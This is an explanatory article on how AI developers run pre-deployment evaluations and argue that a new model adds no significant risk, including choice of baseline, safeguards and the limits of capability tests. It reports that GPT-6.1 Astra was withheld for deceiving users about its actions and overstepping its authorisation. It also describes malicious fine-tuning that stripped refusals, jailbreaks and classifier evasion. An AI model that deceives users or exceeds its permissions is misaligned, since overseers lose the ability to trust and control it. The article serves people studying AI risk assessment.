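# Pre-deployment safety evaluations and the claim that a new AI model adds no significant risk

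## What the claim of no significant added risk says, and how a developer reaches it

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that a developer runs before it releases the model, or before it lets its own staff use the model widely. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI report the results in a system card, a document that comes out with the model and sets out what the company tested and what it concluded about safety. The conclusion is often a comparison. The company does not claim that the model is harmless, only that it adds no significant risk to a world that already has other models, search engines and textbooks in it. ("Significant" may mean large enough to matter, or merely large enough for a statistical test to pick up.)

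A company decides what to test for based on its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it watches and what it does when a model becomes too dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger protections. A threshold is based on a threat model, which is a description of how a model could lead to serious harm, including who would be involved and what steps they would have to take. The most common threat models involve help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

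Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with a baseline set of tools. Companies use different baselines. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards a known biological threat, compared with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. Companies add safeguards to keep dangerous uplift from people who might misuse it. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones), and limit who gets access.

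Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a model in use. Marginal risk is the harm the model adds relative to a baseline. The two can differ greatly. If last year's model already gave a would-be poisoner all the help they could use, this year's model has zero marginal risk, while the absolute risk is unchanged.

### From candidate model to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated June 9 and is more than 300 pages long. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the version for the general public and has extra safeguards. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards removed and is for a small number of vetted partners.

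Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training and tests several of them, not only the last. One kind, called "helpful-only", lacks the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Testers use it because a model that refuses a question about viruses will score badly even if it could answer it correctly. Anthropic ran its uplift trials, its expert probing and part of its automated biology tests on an early helpful-only snapshot. Applying those results to the final Mythos 5 requires a small assumption, because Anthropic expected the two to be broadly similar in the capabilities that matter for risk but did not compare them directly.

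In the automated tests, software sets the model a task and grades the answer. To assess risks from known biological weapons, Anthropic used long virology tasks, virology questions with images, and a test of whether the model can get DNA designs past the screening of gene-synthesis orders. For novel weapons, it used, among other things, an RNA design problem with a human benchmark from 57 skilled participants. Other sets of tests cover hacking, AI research and the model's conduct, such as whether it misleads users or takes reckless actions to finish a job.

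Developers then test the model with people. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what it gives them. In an uplift trial, some participants work with the model and others without it; in Anthropic's chemistry trial, seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet. In a separate, harmless exercise, six PhD biologists, each with a partner skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Although only six teams took part, Anthropic regarded the results as the strongest single sign that the model was nearing its higher biology threshold.

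Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house and brought in outside evaluators, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, on particular questions. Outsiders may not get long. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates: the biosecurity group got access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. Even in that time the testing changed the product. An early variant without biological classifiers refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading DNA screening, where earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. (Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.)

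The developer then compares the new model's scores with those of its older models. On tests of skills such as exploit development, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8, but only modestly higher than Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model from April 2026. Its behaviour was roughly level with that of Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview. Next, the developer judges the new model against the framework, which Anthropic does separately for each threat model.

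| Threat model | Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5 | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons ("CB-1") | Treats the model as over the threshold | Specific, actionable information that saves even experts substantial time |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons ("CB-2") | Below the threshold, though far less clearly than earlier models | Weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors |
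| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Applies to the model; risk very low and no higher than for Mythos Preview | Alignment comparable to Opus 4.8; no greater ability to act covertly than earlier models |
| Automated research in key fields | Does not apply | Not close to replacing senior researchers; no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI |

Developers decide internally whether a model is safe enough to release. At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people deciding in both cases work for the company that wants to sell the model, which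 doesn't make their judgement wrong but is a reason to look closely at the argument they publish.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers that detect topics including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When one triggers in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice of the switch.

### Three claims that sound alike

"No significant added risk" can mean at least three things: that the model falls below a danger threshold, that it is no riskier than its predecessor, or that it adds little to what other companies already offer. People often confuse these claims, which need different evidence. Anthropic makes all three about Mythos 5, each about a different risk.

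Anthropic makes a threshold claim about novel weapons. The threshold is whether a model can replace the scarce human experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 can't, at least in most fields. OpenAI made the same kind of claim for its GPT-5.6 models, which it called a meaningful step up in cyber capability but still below "Critical", the highest level in its framework. Such a claim can be true even when risk has increased a lot, because a model can move from far below the threshold to just below it. Anthropic openly acknowledges the added risk in the same passage of the card that places Mythos 5 below the threshold, describing the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model".

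For misaligned behaviour, Anthropic relies on the predecessor claim. It does not believe that Mythos 5 raises this risk beyond what it had assessed for Mythos Preview, and in its launch announcement it described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. How reassuring the predecessor claim is depends on how risky Mythos Preview was, and Anthropic says the risk is higher than it was for models before Mythos Preview.

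A model can also pass the comparison with its predecessor but fail the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which makes it more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol if misused. The card also describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

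The market claim is the easiest to misread. Anthropic thinks that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also says it does not currently assess the risk of such access as higher than for other models on the market. But this compares only the chance of access. An equal chance means an equal risk only if the models are equally dangerous, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most capable model it has trained.

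A developer can still release a model that has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) lists its ratings as Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's framework permits this if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic says it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary protections are already in place, since the question is then "less load-bearing". For such models, the case for release depends mostly on the safeguards, and the capability tests mainly show how good the safeguards have to be.

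### Risk as a sum over threat models

It is easier to see what each test contributes if one writes the risk out:

R = Σᵢ nᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ

The sum runs over the threat models i. For each of them, n is the number of attempts in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds given the model and its safeguards, and h is the severity of the harm when one does succeed. For misuse, an attempt is something a person does. For misaligned behaviour, one can count as an attempt each occasion on which the model tries to do something harmful on its own account. The claim of no significant added risk then becomes

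R(new model) − R(baseline) ≤ m

where m is the margin, the largest increase that the developer considers acceptable. The predecessor claim uses the older model as the baseline, and the market claim uses competitors' models. The threshold claim doesn't fit the inequality at all, since it concerns an ability that feeds into p and involves no subtraction. As for m, phrases like "very low" and "sufficiently minimize" do not put a number on it.

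Suppose, using invented figures, that people attempt some kind of attack 200 times a year, and that 0.5% of attempts succeed with the tools they already have. The expected number of successes is 200 × 0.005 = 1.0 a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 0.75%, the expected number becomes 200 × 0.0075 = 1.5. The developer could truthfully report that the model raised the success rate by a quarter of a percentage point, which sounds negligible, although it increased the expected harm by 50%. If each success killed a thousand people, the model would account for 500 more expected deaths a year.

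No test in the Mythos 5 card measures p directly, and probably none could, because that would mean letting people attempt the attack. The tests instead measure proxies that should rise and fall with p. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard practical questions, SecureBio scored an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra at about 61%, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the human experts' score of 21.6%. That three-point gain may not change the chance that an attack succeeds if attackers get stuck in the laboratory rather than in desk research. But it could raise that chance by much more than the quarter of a point in the illustration if the questions cover the step where attempts usually fail.

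Proxies can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because people can feel that it has helped them enormously while p stays close to zero. In Anthropic's biological scenario trial, non-expert teams reported moderate to high uplift on most of the steps, yet stress-testing found critical gaps in all five of their plans. The chemistry participants' plans were plausible on paper but depended on unvalidated physics and on overcoming scaling problems that the model could not solve.

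The tests barely measure the other two factors, severity and the number of attempts. Severity comes from the threat model. The developer has to judge the number of attempts from what it knows about the world. Anthropic, for example, writes that it does not currently assess that states are prioritising attempts to reach Mythos 5's biological capabilities. The number can also change, because more people may try an attack if a tool makes it look easier. In the illustration, a rise from 200 attempts to 300 with the success rate still at 0.5% also gives 1.5 expected successes, but a capability test would not detect any change.

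Safeguards reduce p. Suppose that the new model, without safeguards, would raise the success rate to 2%, and that every attacker the safeguards stop goes back to the old tools, with a success rate of 0.5%. To hold the average at 0.75%, the safeguards have to stop five attackers in six (⅙ × 2% + ⅚ × 0.5% = 0.75%). To bring it back to 0.5%, they have to stop every attacker. Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 works the same way, with the older model in place of the old tools. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because its classifiers detect these tasks and pass them to Opus 4.8. The added cyber risk relative to Opus 4.8 then depends largely on how often attackers get past the classifiers, and Anthropic calls getting past them "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

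### When testing ends in a restriction or a halt

Developers do not always conclude that they can release a model to everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it only to selected partners. Two months later it put a somewhat more capable model on general sale as Fable 5. Lower capability can't explain that decision, and Anthropic credits new safeguards with making general release possible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, still describes the same split between a public and a restricted version. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, announcing before the launch that advanced cybersecurity work would at first be open only to a group of testers.

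An outright halt is rarer. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview for *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, and was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also overstepped its authorisation by pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission and at times turning to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models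 instead. The next flagship OpenAI released to the public was GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it behaved worse than its predecessor, even though it was more capable than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. This counts against the suspicion that developers run these tests only to confirm a decision they have already made. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the halt in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but argued that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process alone. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not fix the problem. In the same collection, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, agreed with the decision and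 noted that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely this particular model was to cause harm. OpenAI had found that the model deceived users and overstepped its permissions more than its predecessor did, but this does not establish how much expected harm, in the sense of the formula, the model would have added, and better test results would not have established it either.

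## Choosing what the new model is compared with

The inequality R(new model) − R(baseline) ≤ m lets the developer choose the baseline, and that choice can matter more than the test results. Alaga and Chen (2025) describe two options in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the already available models that enable the most risk. Developers also compare a new model with their own previous one, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

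In a hypothetical example, 5% of novices succeed at a hazardous laboratory task with the tools of 2023, 20% with the developer's last model, 22% with the best rival model, and 24% with the new model.

| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Success with the new model | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2023 (pre-AI) | 5% | 24% | 19 points |
| Developer's last model | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
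| Best rival model (post-AI) | 22% | 24% | 2 points |

All of these results are correct. The 19 points measure how much AI has raised a novice's chances since 2023. The 4 points measure what changes for someone who would otherwise have used the developer's older model. The 2 points measure what the developer could prevent by not releasing the new model, assuming that everyone denied it can use the rival model instead. If the developer had declared an increase of up to 5 points acceptable, the new model would fail when compared with the tools of 2023 but pass when compared with either the developer's older model or the rival model.

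A model that trails the market does even better on the post-AI measure. If it lifts novices to 21%, it adds nothing to what the best rival offers, but it adds 16 points to what people could do in 2023. A company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never add risk by this measure.

The 2-point increase also depends on what attackers can get from the rival model. If the 22% comes from a test without safeguards, and the rival's classifiers limit real attackers to 8%, then a new model released without comparable protection adds 16 points. A post-AI comparison of capability scores alone would not show this.

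A pre-AI baseline stays fixed, but someone has to estimate it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then adds the models to the scenario. This works less well for loss of control, because that risk did not exist before AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It says that marginal risk is usually the better measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but not where it creates a new one. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

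### What the companies' policies specify

Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. They recommend that developers name the baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk from AI before it becomes unacceptable. They worry that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each new model look safe while the total risk grows.

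That shift was already under way in 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted thirteen organisations with a published safety framework. At least six explicitly or implicitly allowed for comparison with competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

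Companies word the comparison quite differently in their frameworks. In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft counts the uplift a model gives beyond currently available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon, in its framework from the same month, refers to uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include other AI models. Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Taken literally, this would allow two companies with equally dangerous models to each point to the other's, and neither model would reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition.

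Anthropic has changed its position several times. According to Williams and colleagues, its original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

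Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 8, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It cites a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen.

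In exchange, the policy attaches duties to the argument. A footnote defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower in light of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high in absolute terms, and relies partly on such an analysis to go ahead, it has to publish

- what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors';
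- how the comparison affected its risk assessment;
- any benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report along with the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic has also committed to acknowledging when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. These commitments constrain an argument that is convenient for Anthropic, but Anthropic itself decides whether the absolute risk is significant and whether the analysis played a major role.

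The same policy also contains a nearly pre-AI baseline. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons refers to the experts a team would "otherwise" have to recruit, and a footnote explains "otherwise" using the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Better rival models therefore can't raise this threshold. The footnote applies only to novel weapons.

OpenAI likewise fixes the baseline for its thresholds and lets the baseline for its safeguards move. Its baseline for biological and chemical weapons, the tools of 2021, is the same in the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. But when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one of its inputs is the risk that other companies' models already pose. A separate clause covers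 the case where another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area, on three conditions:

1. The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. OpenAI publicly acknowledges it.
3. OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

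OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no such clause, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI added it. The current text may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later, when OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, it still referred to the April 2025 version.

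Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of its protocols depended partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Williams and colleagues report that version 3.0, released in September 2025, dropped this condition. The remaining provision mostly concerns protecting model weights from theft. Google DeepMind may adjust the security level if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. This reasoning is fairly strong, since a thief gains little from stealing a model when a comparable one is free to download.

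### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The post-AI baseline matters most for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model as it could one running on its own servers, and anyone with the skill can train the refusals away. For this reason, OpenAI gave more importance to the comparison with existing models when it prepared gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, than it had for earlier releases.

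In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Developers of earlier open-weight models had typically reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but that rate is a poor guide to how a retrained version would behave. The OpenAI team did the retraining itself, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning. It assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

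The team started from a nearly final snapshot of the larger gpt-oss model and first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to near 0%, and the model kept its performance on general science questions. For biology, the team then trained the model to search the web while reasoning. The training data included public biology datasets, expert material, and laboratory protocols containing errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text.

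It compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its High threshold. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. Its lead over the open models varied by test. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, was slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding errors in protocols, and scored within noise of all three open models on long written questions about biological threats. Both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss significantly outperformed the competitors on TroubleshootingBench, a new set of questions about protocols that experts had used in their own laboratories and that aren't available online. On four further tests run with SecureBio,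 the fine-tuned versions scored similarly to o3 and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek with web browsing.

Fine-tuning barely improved the model's cybersecurity performance. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, no model solved anything without hints. The model had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be acceptable to someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

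OpenAI researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was openly available, without significantly advancing the frontier. This finding contributed to the company's decision to release the model.

How much the comparison supports that conclusion depends on the baseline. The team did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This overstates the risk gpt-oss adds, which makes a finding of little added risk more convincing. The comparison with o3 probably understates the added risk. Nobody outside OpenAI could download o3 without refusals. The team used that version as an upper bound on what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the public one or splitting a harmful request into innocent pieces. If attackers could get much less than that, gpt-oss added more risk than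 the comparison suggests.

The comparison was also noisy, because some of the tests had confidence intervals several points wide, about the size of the gap to DeepSeek. The baseline also changed during the work. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so the external tests left them out. But OpenAI did not rely on the open-model comparison alone, because a model that mostly scores below o3 is also likely to be below the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk too, since a series of open releases could raise risk to dangerous levels even if no single release adds much.

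*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is stricter about open weights. It accepts that comparing a new model with others is useful, but calls it a "slippery slope" to base an open release on how much risk it adds to the previous one, since no one can undo either release.

More than a year after gpt-oss was released, most evaluations of open-weight models still don't systematically compare them with existing tools and proprietary models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The framework proposes basing the level of scrutiny on how a model compares with the closed frontier. A model that exceeds that frontier would get intensive testing and outside audits, while one well below it would get a simplified evaluation.

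Amazon's Ergo would be hard to place on that scale. In its December 1 announcement, Amazon (2026) compares the open-weight model's capability with that of named open and closed rivals. On DeepSWE, a coding test, Ergo scores 74.2%, ahead of the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2%). On Terminal-Bench Science, it scores 21.3%, far behind Claude Opus 5.5 (61.2%) and GPT-6 Astra (67.9%). Ergo would get the strictest scrutiny if judged by DeepSWE and the lightest if judged by Terminal-Bench Science. Neither test measures how much a model helps with weapons or attacks. If Amazon applied the 2025 wording of its safety framework, Ergo's uplift would also depend on what counts as an existing tool. Internet search is a low baseline, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that scores 77.9% on DeepSWE, is a much higher one, at least for coding-related skills.

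### Whether other people's risks are an excuse

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues brought marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to the risks from existing technology, into the debate over open models in 2024. This comparison is useful because if a would-be attacker can get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits. Absolute risk is also much harder to estimate than marginal risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances no one has observed.

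Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. European transport regulation has a principle known by its French initials as GAMAB, roughly "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art, which is a demanding standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Aviation also has absolute limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the rule that failures preventing continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and contrasts it with AI developers' differing baselines.

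In practice, a company rarely knows enough about its rivals. It would have to establish that the other model has the dangerous capability, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not raise the total risk. In May 2025, Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, so it applied the stronger protections as a precaution. Judging another company's model from outside would have been much harder. Competitive pressure also gives a company a reason to overrate its rivals' capabilities and underrate their safeguards.

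Even with perfect information, the argument only works if the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues say that, for misuse, this requires attackers to know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the last condition unlikely because models have different strengths. The argument fails more plainly for accidents, because if one model gives harmful medical advice, a second model with the same fault harms a second group of users.

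The post-AI baseline therefore seems most defensible for deliberate misuse when an equally capable model is already free to download. It is much less defensible when the existing model is closed, because its owner could still fix or withdraw it. It is weaker still for misaligned behaviour, because each additional system is another chance for something to go wrong.

Some critics object that there are too few frontier developers for any one developer's share of the risk to be negligible. If each of four developers independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% with three of them and 34.4% with all four. The fourth developer adds 7.3 percentage points, a significant increase. If the other three are far more reckless and each have a 60% chance, they bring the total to 93.6% by themselves, and the fourth, still at 10%, adds only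 0.64 points. Its marginal risk is more than 90% lower than in the first case because its rivals are more dangerous.

The small figure is right about the fourth developer's choice. In the reckless world, stopping that developer would save almost no one, and effort is better spent on the other three. But the other three can reason the same way, and if all four do, they go ahead with a risk that none of them would accept from a single company. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises a related worry about counting competitors' expected future models: each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

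Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet some legal systems hold every owner liable. The analogy supports shared responsibility for harm that several companies help to cause. It less clearly covers a company whose model no attacker used because a better one was available. Research on dangerous viruses is a partial counterexample, because people in that field sometimes accept that one more laboratory adds little risk if several already work with the same virus. Unlike most frontier AI developers, however, those laboratories are strictly regulated.

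Anthropic's defence is that it does more good by staying at the frontier than by leaving the frontier to less careful developers. This claim is about benefits as well as risks, so an estimate of marginal risk can't settle it. If safety research at a leading company makes everyone's models safer, the company could lower the total risk even while its own model adds some. Outsiders have little means of checking whether a company has this effect, and every developer has an interest in believing that it does.

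OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's partly addresses the objection about a race to the weakest protections. But suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attackers and the rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could drop to 55% and still meet the condition. If other companies had the same rule, they could all settle just above the least careful one. The only other limit is the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI has put no number on "meaningfully".

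Comparison with competitors can also raise safety standards. Once a model can automate AI research, and there is strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic commits to matching or exceeding their overall risk reduction, delaying development if necessary. If it has clear evidence that it is alone in the lead, it will delay as needed until it can make such a case for its own model or loses the lead. If a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

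## Inferring from capability tests that a model is below a danger threshold

Whatever baseline a company chooses, it still has to find out what its new model can do. The most reassuring result is that the model lacks an ability on which the harm depends. The developer then doesn't need to guess how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage they would do, because the model couldn't help any of them. Evaluators call this ruling out a capability. The argument has four steps:

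1. A model can contribute to a given harm only if it has ability A.
2. A model that has A can also do task T, because T is easier than A or a necessary part of it.
3. Testers tried hard to get the model to do T, and it failed.
4. Therefore the model lacks A and can't contribute to the harm.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each premise can fail.

Suppose the threat is a novice making a known virus with a model's help. Let A be the ability to guide the novice through all the laboratory work, and T the ability to spot errors in a written protocol. Premise 1 fails if some attackers need less than A. A trained biologist who is stuck on one step needs help only with that step, so a model too weak to guide a novice could still be dangerous in an expert's hands. (Trials in which people use the model can catch some of this.)

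Premise 2 requires T to be a good proxy for A. We have a decent sense of which skills go together in people. For example, someone who can't multiply can't do calculus. Skills go together less predictably in models, so a model that fails a task people find easy may still succeed at one they find hard. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. Yet it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and in an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success.

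Premise 3 fails if the testers make too few attempts. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, it will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the testers may conclude that it can't do the task. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts, and can recognise a success, has a 99% chance of getting at least one.

Saying that a model failed a test also requires a pass mark, and a developer who sets one after seeing the results can put it just above them. Anthropic's biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had no clear pass mark. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. No team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which suggests that the model was well below the threshold for novel weapons. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working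 days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and most participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours without it. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards, agreed that the model was below the threshold but wanted to know what number would have put it above. Without such a number, a developer can call each new result a modest improvement on the last until a model has crossed the threshold.

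Google DeepMind builds in a safety margin by setting an "alert threshold" below each danger threshold. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the danger threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, although Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the danger threshold. The margin's reliability depends on the company's estimate of how fast its models improve between tests.

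### What a failed test proves

Testers learn more from a model's success than from its failure. If a model completes a task once, and the testers check that it didn't cheat, they know it can do the task. If it fails, they know only that it didn't do the task with the prompts, tools, time and training they gave it. At best, they can conclude that attackers who put in no more effort than they did would also fail.

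Better elicitation can greatly improve a model's test results. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues limited themselves to the computing budget of a modest attacker, eight hours on one high-end AI chip. Without help from a stronger model, they improved an agent's performance on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises, by more than 40% relative to its starting score. Google DeepMind used the same exercises in its cyber tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that letting models work for longer on simulated network attacks, with 100 million tokens (chunks of text) instead of 10 million, improved their results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Using more tokens takes money but hardly any skill, so a model's failure at 10 million tokens is weak evidence that it would fail for an attacker who can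 pay for 100 million.

The gains are not always large. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, its hacking scores barely improved. A failure after that much effort is much better evidence that a model lacks a capability than a failure with a standard prompt, so developers who want to rule one out need tests of this kind.

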